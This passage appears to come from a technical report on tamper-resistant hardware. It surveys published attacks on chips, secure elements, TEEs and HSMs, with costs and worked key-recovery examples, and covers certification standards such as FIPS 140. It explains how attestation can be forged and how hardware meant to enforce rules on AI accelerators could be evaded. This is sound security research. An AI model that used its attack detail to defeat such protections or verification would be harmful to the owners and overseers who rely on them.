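After the contest, Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work, how hard it is to inject several faults and how much a laser attack costs. These revisions are useful because the company had already put the chip through months of outside testing. The contestants were also in much the same position as a device's owner, since nobody was guarding the chips and they had plenty of one-dollar chips to ruin.

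In July 2025 Raspberry Pi released a revised chip, the A4, which fixed four of the five flaws. *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that the company changed the wiring layers, including the built-in start-up program, and withdrew unsold stock of the old version. Chips already in products can't get these changes, though owners can avoid two of the attacks by disabling certain features. The fifth flaw, in the permanent memory, remains. IOActive's method can detect whether at least one bit in a pair is 1, so Raspberry Pi suggests storing each secret bit as 01 or 10, which the method can't distinguish.

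The A4 lasted a little over a year before someone published a break. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes recovering a secret from an A4 whose detectors were set to maximum sensitivity. The team narrowed down where to aim by observing the faint light that transistors emit, then restored debugging access with laser pulses at two positions. The attack required destructive preparation and about $250,000 of equipment. That is far more than Courdesses's rig cost, but Ledger Donjon used the laboratory it already had, so $250,000 isn't necessarily the minimum.

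Masking has held up better so far. The second RP2350 challenge, launched with the A4, offered $20,000 for a practical side-channel attack on the chip's masked encryption. After almost six months without a winner, Raspberry Pi made the task easier by switching off the random ordering of operations, according to *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*. It later moved the deadline to 31 October 2026. In its own tests, Raspberry Pi could distinguish a key of all zeros from one of all ones, but couldn't narrow down an ordinary key by much. These results are encouraging, though $20,000 may not attract the people best able to carry out such an attack.

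### EUCLEAK and the certified chips

The RP2350 is an inexpensive general-purpose chip. Bank cards, passports and login keys use secure elements, which are small chips built to protect cryptographic keys and tested much more strictly. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reported a flaw in Infineon's secure elements that went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 high-level certification evaluations. The affected products included the YubiKey 5 series, widely used USB keys for logging in to websites.

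The flaw was in ECDSA, another signature method. Each signature uses a fresh secret number k. If d is the private key, h a fingerprint of the message and r a public number derived from k, the chip calculates

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

where n is a fixed public number and "mod n" means taking the remainder after division by n. The inverse k⁻¹ is the number that leaves 1 when multiplied by k. Since h, r and s are public, anyone who learns k can find the private key:

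d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod n

For example, let n = 23, d = 7, k = 5, h = 4 and r = 3. The signature value s is then 5. An attacker who learns k calculates sk − h = 5 × 5 − 4 = 21 and divides by r = 3 to get the private key, d = 7.

Infineon's software calculated k⁻¹ through a chain of divisions whose timing depended on the numbers involved. It first masked k by multiplying it by a random number, but this mask was only 32 bits long, according to Roche's slides on *EUCLEAK*. An attacker could work out the masked value from the timing, then try all 4.3 billion possible masks until one gave the right private key. The flaw may have lasted so long partly because researchers had considered this way of calculating inverses safe. Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on it.

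The attack requires a few minutes of access to the device and about €10,000 of equipment, including the computer. The later calculations took 24 hours, but Roche thinks more engineering could cut that to less than one hour. Developing the attack took two years, with long pauses. Roche's company, NinjaLab, practised on a smartcard that had a similar chip and let NinjaLab choose the keys. An attacker who wants to copy a YubiKey must also open its plastic case, and repair the case if they want to return the key unnoticed. If the account also needs a password, the attacker has to steal that separately. NinjaLab advises people to keep using affected keys because they still protect against phishing.

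Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, switched to its own software in May 2024, but owners of older keys can't update them. Infineon decided to make the mask as long as the numbers it protects, which is 256 bits for YubiKeys. The flaw also affected Infineon's TPMs, the chips that help many computers start securely and prove what software they are running, so a computer's owner could extract its attestation keys.

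A more recent attack used a laser on the certified Samsung chip in Tangem cards, which store cryptocurrency keys. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* describes how a single laser pulse made the card accept a new password without the old one, which gave the team control of the funds. The laboratory is part of Ledger, which sells competing products, and it told Tangem about the flaw in February 2026. Tangem can't fix existing cards because they can't receive updates.

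The Samsung chip detected many of the laser pulses. It appeared to record each detection in permanent memory, and the cards stopped working for good after about 256 detections. The team then monitored the chip's power use and cut the supply whenever the chip began to write. With this change, cards survived for more than a day instead of a few minutes. Like a smartcard's shield, the alarm needed power from the attacker.

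Finding the right settings took a long time and required a laboratory worth about $250,000. After that, each card took about two hours, and every attempt in the team's tests succeeded. At that rate, one laboratory could break into 1,000 cards in 2,000 hours, or about a working year. The attack leaves visible damage, so a thief couldn't return the card unnoticed.

TROPIC01 also keeps its most sensitive secrets in a separate circuit that the main processor can't read, so running an unauthorised program didn't immediately reveal them. Ledger Donjon spent a month trying to reach them and failed. Tropic Square then examined the barrier and found a way through. After learning that this was possible, the Ledger team tried again and found vulnerabilities that together defeated the protection completely.

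## Processors that are protected while their memory is exposed

A secure element holds everything it protects on one small chip, but a server processor can't, because its programs need hundreds of gigabytes of memory. That memory sits in separate modules plugged into the motherboard, and anyone who opens the case can reach the wires to them. Processor makers therefore encrypt the data sent over these wires, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers presented four attacks that get around the encryption with less than $1,000 of equipment.

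### What a TEE promises a cloud customer

A company that rents a server normally has to trust the cloud provider, whose administrators can read the memory of any program on it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor meant to remove that need. It can hide a computation from the provider and produce a signed attestation that it ran the customer's code (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*).

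Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Nvidia offers a similar feature for its GPUs. In *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, the Intel engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021) write that cloud providers would like to tell their customers, "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data".

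The physical boundary of this protection is the processor package. Inside it, data are unencrypted, and access rules stop the provider's software from reading them. Data leaving for memory pass through an encryption engine on the way out. Intel (2026) describes the current scheme in a technical paper, *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*. The memory modules, their sockets and the wires all lie outside the boundary. (Some attacks never touch the wires, such as XCA's *Mior* (2026), which defeats SEV-SNP with software alone.)

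### Old data that still decrypt

Memory outside the package needs three kinds of protection. Confidentiality means an outsider can't read the data. Integrity means the processor detects any alteration. Freshness means the processor gets the latest data written to a location, not an older version.

Encryption alone doesn't provide freshness, the assurance that the processor reads back the latest data it wrote. Suppose a protected program allows three guesses at a PIN and keeps the number of remaining tries in encrypted memory, where "3" is stored as X7 and "2" as P4. After a wrong guess, the processor tries to replace X7 with P4. An attacker who can't decrypt either value can still block that write, so the program reads X7 again and finds three tries left.

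| Event | Program writes | Memory holds | Program reads back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | X7 | 3 |
| First wrong guess | 2 | P4 | 2 |
| Second wrong guess, write discarded | 1 | P4 | 2 |
| Third wrong guess, write discarded | 1 | P4 | 2 |

The attacker can now make unlimited guesses. A check code stored with the data wouldn't prevent this, because P4 and its code were both valid when the processor wrote them. A version number in the same memory wouldn't help either, since the attacker can restore the old number along with the old data.

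The processor therefore has to keep some record inside the package, where nobody can roll it back. The simplest record would be a counter for each line of memory, the 64-byte unit in which processors fetch data. But a terabyte contains about 17 billion lines, so 8-byte counters would fill 128 gigabytes.

The original SGX solved this by arranging the counters in a tree. The counters stay in ordinary memory, but each group of eight has its own counter, which changes whenever any of the eight changes. Those group counters are also grouped by eight, and so on, until the few at the top fit inside the processor. An attacker who restores an old line must also restore the counters above it, and can't reach the top ones.

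This is secure, but it slows memory access and takes up space. According to Johnson and colleagues, each extra level lets the tree cover eight times as much memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that Intel wanted to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. That would take four more levels, and each can add a trip to memory when the processor doesn't already have the counter it needs. If every eight lines need one extra line for counters and check codes, the tree also takes up a seventh as much space as the data, or about 146 gigabytes for a terabyte.

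Intel left the tree out of its server processors. Johnson and colleagues called this a trade-off between performance and security, and listed what was lost. The table combines their list with information from Intel's 2026 paper, which also covers an optional integrity mode.

| Protection against physical attack | Original SGX | Servers, default mode | Servers, integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Partial | Partial |
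| Integrity | Yes | No | Partial |
| Freshness | Yes | No | No |

The integrity mode adds a 28-bit check code to each line of memory, so a random alteration has about one chance in 270 million of passing. The processor stores the code in space normally used to correct memory errors, which makes the server somewhat less reliable. The code depends on the encrypted data, their address and a key, but not on when the processor wrote them, so old data still pass if someone puts them back at the same address with their old code.

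### Four attacks with an interposer

An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues had already used this kind of access to the memory bus to work out what an enclave was doing from the addresses it used, which SGX doesn't encrypt. But Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs often argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could carry out such an attack.

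The newer attacks are much cheaper. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Memory | Protection attacked | What the interposer does | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Redirects reads and writes | under €50 |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | SGX | Records traffic | under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Records traffic | under $1,000 |
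| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Discards writes | $159 |

All four also require control of the server's operating system or of the hypervisor, the software that runs its virtual machines. An outsider would struggle to get both kinds of access, but a server's owner already has them.

**Battering RAM** makes two addresses point to the same memory location. This is especially damaging for SGX on servers, which encrypts all enclaves with a single key. If an address in the attacker's enclave points to a victim's data, the processor decrypts that data for the attacker. Intel's reply to the researchers, *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks for Intel Confidential Computing* (2025), accepts that the attack can read and write SGX memory at will and can be used against attestation keys. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) acknowledges that its virtual machines may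 lose confidentiality and integrity.

Intel's firmware checks for duplicate addresses only when the server starts. The interposer behaves normally until that check is over and then begins redirecting memory accesses, so the server's own software doesn't detect it. A person who opened the case could still see the interposer. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says that limited physical access to the motherboard is enough to carry out the attack. Intel and AMD issued software fixes in response to the same team's BadRAM attack of 2024, but those fixes didn't stop the new attack.

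**WireTap** and **TEE.fail** only read memory traffic. They work because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form under a given key. An attacker who can work out some of the data can build a dictionary matching encrypted forms to their contents and use it to look up the rest.

For example, many programs calculate a signature by working through a secret number k a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to pick an entry from a table. Suppose the groups are two bits long and the program copies each chosen entry to the same location. Suppose also that the attacker has learned that entries 0, 1, 2 and 3 appear there as F2, A9, 7C and D5. If the wires then carry D5, F2 and 7C, the program picked entries 3, 0 and 2. In binary these are 11, 00 and 10, so k is 110010, or 50. As in the EUCLEAK attack on Infineon's chips, anyone who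 knows k can calculate the private key.

The WireTap attack extracted an SGX attestation key from a server with DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that an attacker can build the interposer from second-hand electronics. According to the test-equipment maker Keysight (2025), the team slowed the memory down because the recording equipment couldn't keep up with it.

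TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues in an overlapping team at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended the method to DDR5 and to whole virtual machines. They needed tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. Their equipment could record only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, so they changed the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. They recovered Intel's attestation key from a single signing operation. Accounts of the time needed range from three minutes, in a report that Schneier quotes, to about 15 in the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

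On AMD's newest servers, the team recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine running OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't stop someone from recording the signals on the memory wires.

A slowed memory bus and a bulky instrument beside the server make these attacks easier to notice. That matters less once the attacker has the key, because they can remove the equipment and keep signing.

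*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a much less noticeable attack. It uses a compact board that a visitor can install in minutes and that runs at the memory's full speed. After that one visit, the attack runs entirely in software. The $159 covers the parts for one board when building ten, but not research or assembly labour. DDR5's new command format had made Battering RAM's redirection impractical, so the team found a way to make a memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. The old data stay in place, as in the PIN example.

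The most serious results concern TDX. Each virtual machine has tables that map its addresses to physical memory, and Intel's firmware prepares a new table by filling it with blank entries. If DDRop discards those writes, data that the attacker left in that memory earlier are used as the entries. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any part of the server's memory.

In TDX's default mode, the team used this to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory unencrypted. Each attempt has a 50% chance of working, so at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The team then restored the original data, and the virtual machine kept running with its attestation unchanged. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this was the first attack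 to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system as well as its confidentiality.

The integrity mode blocks that attack but not a second one, in which the attacker starts a virtual machine containing any software they like. TDX stores a fingerprint of this software, called the launch measurement, in memory encrypted with that machine's own key, so the attacker can replace the fingerprint with a trusted program's without causing a mismatch. When a customer asks for an attestation, Intel's firmware signs the false fingerprint.

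### What a distant verifier can still conclude

In Intel's attestation, Intel certifies a key that belongs to one processor, a small Intel program uses that key to certify a second key, and the second key signs the reports. TEE.fail extracted the processor's key, so the team could certify its own second keys and sign any report on any computer, without a TEE. *Physical integrity* describes a forged report that contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest trust level, "UpToDate".

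Checking a forged report more carefully doesn't expose it, because the processor's certificate is genuine and correctly shows that the machine had every security update. A report is still some evidence that it wasn't forged by a remote hacker who has never touched a genuine server, but it is very weak evidence that the owner didn't forge it, since the owner could do so for the price of some second-hand equipment.

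An owner who extracts the key from one processor can forge reports for any number of computers, though a verifier who keeps a list of processor certificates could notice that many machines are using the same one. That check wouldn't detect DDRop, because each report comes from a different genuine processor, but DDRop requires a separate interposer for each server. At the published price, the parts for 1,000 servers would cost about $159,000, plus labour.

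Secret Network, a blockchain service built on SGX, gave all of its participating machines the same master key, so it had the same weakness as pay-television cards that shared one secret. Chuang and colleagues showed that the owner of one machine could extract a key from its enclave and use it to get the master key, without forging any attestation.

TEE.fail also undermined the attestation of Nvidia GPUs, although the team didn't break into a GPU. A customer who wants a protected GPU has to check the reports from the processor and the GPU, and confirm that both devices are in the same machine. Dstack, a tool for running software under TDX, relied on the processor's TEE for that last check. With a forged processor report, the team could present a genuine GPU report from a different computer as its own. The team ran two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, without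 TEE protection, and both passed Nvidia's attestation.

An accurate report from a GPU is therefore of little use to a remote verifier who can't tell which machine the GPU is in. The result doesn't show that anyone can extract keys from Nvidia's chips.

### The makers' replies

Intel and AMD both responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that their TEEs are not meant to resist this kind of physical tampering. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. AMD had said the same about Battering RAM a month earlier. Intel decided not to issue a CVE (the public identifier for a security flaw) for the DDR4 attacks, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) says the DDR5 attack doesn't change this position.

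The replies are consistent with what the companies had published. Johnson and colleagues stated in 2021 that server SGX had no integrity or freshness protection against hardware attacks, and warned that its encryption protected only against someone who saw the encrypted data once. But their paper also presents TEEs as a way for customers to avoid trusting the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers. A customer who read only that part could easily expect protection that a later table rules out.

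Practical limits also explain the replies. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode, the low-level software it can update after sale. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different physical attack that could be fixed, although AMD considers that attack out of scope too.

### Repairs and what they cost

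Bringing back the tree would restore freshness, but only in new processors, and it would again take the extra memory and time that led Intel to drop it. A smaller tree might be a reasonable compromise. DDRop's TDX attacks tampered with address tables and control data, which take up far less space than customers' programs. A tree covering only those tables and control data could block the forged measurement with much less memory and time, though customers' own data would still be open to replay.

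Software can make dictionaries harder to build. In its 2026 paper, Intel suggests mixing random values into sensitive data and changing them at every write. If a program uses 4 bytes of each 16-byte encryption block for a fresh random number, each value has about 4.3 billion possible encrypted forms, but the program loses a quarter of the space. This makes eavesdropping much harder but does not prevent discarded writes.

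Another approach is to protect the connection itself. Intel already encrypts the link between two processors in the same server, which provides confidentiality, integrity and freshness. That link is easier to protect because both ends can do cryptography, which ordinary memory modules can't. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes securing memory at low cost by protecting the memory interface. Any such scheme would probably need new memory modules, and an attacker might then attack the chips inside them.

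Putting the memory inside the processor package removes the socket where an interposer goes. An attacker would instead have to open the package and reach much finer wires without breaking anything, which is closer to the chip-probing attacks described earlier than to plugging in a board. Data-centre GPUs already have their main memory in the package, mainly for speed. For servers, the drawbacks are that the owner can't add memory or replace a faulty module, and that a package has room for much less memory.

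The only fix for existing servers is to control who has physical access to them. Chuang and colleagues report that, after their disclosure, blockchain services began checking that a machine was in a recognised cloud data centre, or accepting only listed processors. Intel suggests that owners show which processor certificates they hold, so that customers know who is physically responsible for each machine. A tamper-sensing enclosure round the whole server, such as the radio system described earlier, could also raise an alarm if someone opened it to fit an interposer.

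These measures work if the site's operator is honest, though De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a rogue technician, a tampered delivery or a legal order could still give an attacker the brief access that DDRop needs. If the TEE is supposed to restrain the operator, the location check confirms only that the server is in the operator's own building.

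## Failures of software, interfaces and manufacture in sound hardware

A sealed module has to accept commands from outside computers to be useful, and attackers can use those commands too. Anderson's team never found a way into the hardware of IBM's 4758. He reports in *Tamper Resistance* that the attacks he has seen on high-end modules exploited logical flaws rather than physical ones. Such attacks leave the enclosure intact and don't set off any sensors.

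### Extracting a bank's key with permitted commands

Most users of the 4758 ran the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), an IBM banking program. Bond and Anderson found that a programmer with access to the bank's computer could send the module a series of CCA commands that made it leak PINs or keys. *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* describes how Clayton and Bond carried out such an attack in a simulated bank. They wanted the PIN derivation key, which the bank uses to calculate a customer's PIN from the account number. A thief with that key could make fake cards for real accounts and withdraw cash.

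The CCA was meant to prevent this by requiring at least two people for sensitive operations. For example, when banks shared a key for encrypting other keys, they split it into three parts, and three officers each typed one in. The module combined the parts using XOR, which makes a bit of the key 1 if an odd number of the parts have a 1 in that place. If the parts are 0110, 1010 and 0011, the key is 1111. If the third officer types 0010 instead, the key is 1110. That officer knows that the two keys differ only in the last bit, without knowing either key.

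One insider could therefore create thousands of keys with known differences, and finding any one of them would reveal the rest. The keys were for DES, a cipher from the 1970s with 56-bit keys. If a machine tests R keys a second and looks for N keys at once, the average time to find one is

t = 2⁵⁶ / (N × R)

Clayton and Bond used a $995 circuit board that tested 33 million DES keys a second. Trying every key would have taken about 69 years, but when the board searched for any of 16,384 keys at once, the average time to find one was about 37 hours.

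The bank's valuable keys were for triple DES, which applies DES three times using a key with two halves and is far too strong for such a search. But to work with older systems, the CCA also accepted keys with two identical halves, which are only as strong as single DES keys. It also let callers combine halves from different keys. Clayton and Bond used this to make a key whose halves they could work out later. The module treated it as a full-strength key and exported the PIN derivation key encrypted under it.

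An earlier version of the attack, which Bond had proposed in theory, needed three visits to the module, with a week to a month of searching between visits. Clayton and Bond collected everything they needed from the module in one 10-minute session. They then had to run two searches, each of which took between 5 and 37 hours. An insider might well have gone unnoticed, because banks logged almost everything on their mainframes but audited the module's commands poorly.

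IBM released a fix in February 2002. According to University of Cambridge web pages, the person who checks a new key could now complete it but not change it, and the module no longer exported full-strength keys under weak ones. The release also let customers switch the fixes off, in case they wanted the upgrade for other reasons.

Such flaws kept recurring. Anderson says most other hardware security modules (HSMs) were worse than the 4758. He also says Visa sometimes required new commands for new payment features, and these created new weaknesses in every bank's HSMs at once. Many banks now buy expensive HSMs mainly to comply with the rules and rely on other controls to keep attackers away from them. Specialist companies sell firewalls for HSMs.

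### Bugs behind the enclosure

Programming mistakes can do even more damage than badly designed commands. In 2019 Campana and Bédrune found a buffer overflow in a Gemalto HSM. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data than the space reserved for it can hold and overwrites the memory that follows. They found the bug by sending malformed input to the development kit's emulator, a software imitation of the HSM, then confirmed it on a real device. It let them install their own firmware, which stayed in place and could download all the HSM's secrets. An emulator helps attackers because they can crash it thousands of times without risking a real module.

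Mior, the software attack on AMD's SEV-SNP from the previous section, exploits a mistake in how the processor starts up. A small security processor on the chip fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. The ETH Zurich team redirected these writes to a graphics card it controlled. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team believes that the security processor checks its writes by reading them back, so the team needed a device that could return the expected values. Start-up appeared to succeed, but part of the real table was never filled in.

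The hypervisor could then rewrite the table's protections, put a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, and read and change its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, the team copied a harmless machine's fingerprint into a malicious machine, so AMD's security processor signed a false attestation.

Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server), plus a device such as a graphics card. The server's owner has all this, but an outside hacker rarely would. Unlike DDRop, Mior doesn't need a special circuit board in each server, so an owner could repeat it on many servers at little extra cost. The team tested only one processor, from AMD's Zen 5 generation, and thinks the two generations before it may also be vulnerable. AMD prepared a firmware fix and planned to send it to server makers in December 2026.

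The same laboratory had already found related flaws. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) and *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describe attacks that also interfere with the routing of the security processor's memory accesses. Engineers call the *BREAKFAST* attack a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker who lacks a privilege gets a component that has it to act for them. The term also fits the 4758 attack, since the module had the right to export keys and the insider didn't.

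### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

Mior produces an attestation with false contents. A true attestation can also mislead a customer if it describes a different machine from the one they are connected to.

Customers usually connect to a protected server through TLS, the protocol that secures websites. Ordinary TLS uses a certificate to show whose server is at the other end. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines an Intel scheme and a draft standard that replace this certificate with attestation evidence, so the customer knows what software the server runs but not whose server it is. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) distinguishes three attacks.

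| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | An old report | A report that is out of date |
| Diversion | The attestation key of any genuine machine | A valid report from a machine the attacker controls |
| Relay | Data that tie a genuine machine's report to a connection | A true, current report about another machine |

Diverting the connection is dangerous because the customer relies on the security of every machine whose report they would accept. Suppose there are 100,000 such machines, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance that its key has been stolen. About ten keys would be stolen, and an attacker who can redirect the connection needs only one. The TEE.fail team extracted such a key with less than $1,000 of equipment.

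In a relay attack, the attacker forwards the customer's request to a genuine machine and returns that machine's report as their own, so they don't need an attestation key. An owner who could do this might keep one machine that complies with the rules and pass off its reports as coming from others that don't.

Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none prevented relays, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected products included Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (September 2026) rated a relay flaw in older versions of Contrast as critical.

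In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) replies that the fault lies in one way of attaching attestation to a connection, not in the hardware. He works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but his point seems right, because the remedy doesn't need new chips. Sardar proposes setting up the connection first, then asking for a report that includes a fresh random number and a value derived from that connection's keys. He knows of no attack on this method, though work on a formal proof continues.

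*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes having machines also prove which organisation they belong to. This would stop an outsider from diverting customers to a machine in the outsider's garage. It protects customers much less if the organisation itself is the suspect.

### Makers, staff and hidden circuits

A device with secure boot accepts any program signed with the maker's key. Anyone who steals that key, or can order the maker to use it, could write a program that every device of that model would run. An attacker who opens an enclosure usually gets the secrets of one device, but an attacker with the signing key could compromise the whole fleet without touching any device. As a safeguard for devices that restrain AI developers, Petrie and Aarne want the device to accept an update only if enough parties named in advance have approved it.

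Staff can also defeat a sound design. Banks split an HSM's master key between managers so that nobody had all of it, but Anderson found that managers often gave every part to the maintenance engineer to save themselves trouble. One dishonest engineer had the managers type their parts into a laptop that recorded the keystrokes. Anderson also found master keys on paper in a branch's correspondence file, where any of the staff could look them up.

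A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. A rogue employee could add one to the design, one could arrive in a block of circuitry bought from another company, or a factory could insert one during manufacture. Most trojans stay inactive until triggered, for example by a particular input or by a counter reaching a certain value. The trojan might then leak a key or disable the chip. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find it. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all.

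Someone could also interfere with the supply chain without altering any circuit. If the part that enforces rules is a separate component, a factory could divert some AI accelerators before adding it. Petrie and Aarne point out that this is harder when that part is built into the main chip.

### What each check can find

| Check | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the design | Backdoors and mistakes in the design | Changes made in the factory |
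| Scanning random samples | Added, missing or rerouted circuits | Altered chips outside the sample, and subtle changes such as thinner wires |
| Voting between several suppliers' chips | A wrong answer from a minority of chips | Leaked secrets, and flaws that most of the suppliers share |
| Formal verification | Any breach of the stated rules | Missing rules and false assumptions |

Scanning a chip thoroughly means grinding it away and photographing each layer, so inspectors can only scan a sample. If 1% of the chips have a trojan, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% have it, the chance falls to 26%. A trojan in the factory's master patterns would be in every chip, so one scan could reveal it. But the inspectors need a trustworthy design to compare the photographs with, because the photographs will match the design if the trojan is already in it.

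**Voting** means running the same calculation on several suppliers' chips and accepting the majority's answer. If three suppliers' chips each have an independent 1% chance of containing a trojan, the chance that at least two do is about 0.03%. If all three suppliers bought the same block of circuitry, that chance could be close to 1% again. Voting also can't stop one chip from leaking a key it holds. Anderson notes that threshold schemes can protect keys by splitting a key so that several chips have to cooperate to use it.

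**Formal verification** means proving mathematically that a design obeys stated rules. The 4758's operating system was formally verified, but this did not prevent the attacks on the CCA, because the fault was in the CCA's specification. The method has also found real flaws. *TLS and TEEs*, by Cocos AI, says that Sardar's team used the tool ProVerif to show that Cocos AI's product and several others were vulnerable to relay attacks. But a proof about a protocol typically assumes that certain keys stay secret, and an owner with an interposer may be able to extract them.

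### Secret designs and suspicious customers

Many makers keep their designs secret, partly to protect them from competitors and partly to make attacks harder. Secrecy can help, since an attacker who has to reconstruct a circuit needs more time and money. But secrets tend to get out over time. *SKYFALL*, an attack announced alongside Mior, recovered the decrypted contents of AMD's microcode updates from inside the processor. Once somebody has published a secret, the maker can't make it secret again, whereas it can give each device a new key.

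Publishing an attack also has risks. The attack on the 4758 was public by November 2001, about three months before IBM released its fix, and in that time a dishonest bank employee could have copied it. But IBM's update also repaired programming faults unrelated to the attack. The Cambridge researchers presumed that these were found because the publicity led people to examine the code more closely.

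Secrecy is a bigger problem when the two sides distrust each other. A country that has to install hardware restricting its AI accelerators will worry that the hardware might spy on it or let a rival switch the accelerators off. The rival will worry about a loophole that lets the country evade the rules. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the enforcing hardware to be open source and checkable by third parties. But accelerator designs are proprietary, and secure boot leaves the maker in control of the firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest building the enforcing circuits as separate blocks, which the maker could publish while keeping the rest of the chip secret.

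Some companies already publish part of a system. Apple records every production version of its Private Cloud Compute software in a public log, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk. Users' devices connect only to servers whose attested software matches an entry, so Apple would find it hard to run a special version unnoticed. The log covers only software, so it can't reveal a hidden circuit in the chip that signs the attestation.

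Makers could instead show a secret design privately to an inspector. Petrie and Aarne think the parties to an international agreement may not find anyone they all trust to look so deeply into their AI programs. Choosing an inspector for the chips would probably raise the same problem.

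## How tamper resistance is tested and certified

Buyers of security hardware have relied on private inspections for decades. The maker shows its design in confidence to an approved laboratory, which tests the device, and a certification body issues a certificate. HSM buyers usually look for FIPS 140, a US government standard under which the laboratory checks the device against a list of requirements. Smartcard buyers usually look for the Common Criteria, an international scheme under which the laboratory searches for attacks and scores how hard they are.

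### The four levels of FIPS 140

The 1994 version of FIPS 140 set four levels, and later versions kept them. The table lists the main physical requirements of FIPS 140-2, introduced in 2001.

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial components |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering, or locks |
| 3 | A strong case or hard resin, and erasure of the keys if someone opens a lid |
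| 4 | Sensors around the whole module that erase the keys if someone breaks in from any direction, and protection against abnormal temperature and voltage |

At level 3, the laboratory opens any lid to check that this erases the keys, and judges whether someone could remove the case or resin without seriously damaging the module. A circuit board set in hard resin, with no lid, needs no sensors at this level. At level 4, the sensors must detect cutting, drilling, grinding and dissolving before the attacker can reach the keys. The module must also either sense abnormal temperatures or stay secure in tests from −100°C to +200°C.

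The difference between levels 3 and 4 is large. Anderson writes in *Tamper Resistance* that experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack. IBM's 4758 was the first commercial product to reach level 4, and his team failed to break its hardware.

The gap between levels 3 and 4 dates from the drafting of the standard. IBM engineers had proposed six levels. The standard adopted the first three as levels 1 to 3 and the sixth as level 4, and dropped the fourth and fifth. From the 1990s to 2019, many of the better commercial modules were built to fall in this gap, which engineers called "level 3.5" or "3+". IBM also sold a version of the 4758 in this gap. According to Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117*, a copy of the government's data, that version's physical security was level 3 with added protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, although other parts of the design reached level 4.

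Buyers have to check the physical rating as well as the overall level, because the two can differ. For example, the *Modules In Process List* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes Apple's Secure Key Store as level 2 overall with level 3 physical security.

### FIPS 140-3 and the missing level 4 certificates

Critics of FIPS 140-2 complained that it was aimed at outdated technology and did not cover attacks through a module's commands or some side channels. The standard also approved a random-number generator with a backdoor from the US National Security Agency, so a rival government has good reason to want more than a FIPS certificate.

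After about a decade of consultation, the US government approved FIPS 140-3, which took effect in September 2019. It takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 and its tests from ISO/IEC 24759. The new rules are slightly stricter. Level 3 modules must now be protected against abnormal temperatures and voltages or tested under them, and level 4 modules must be protected against fault injection.

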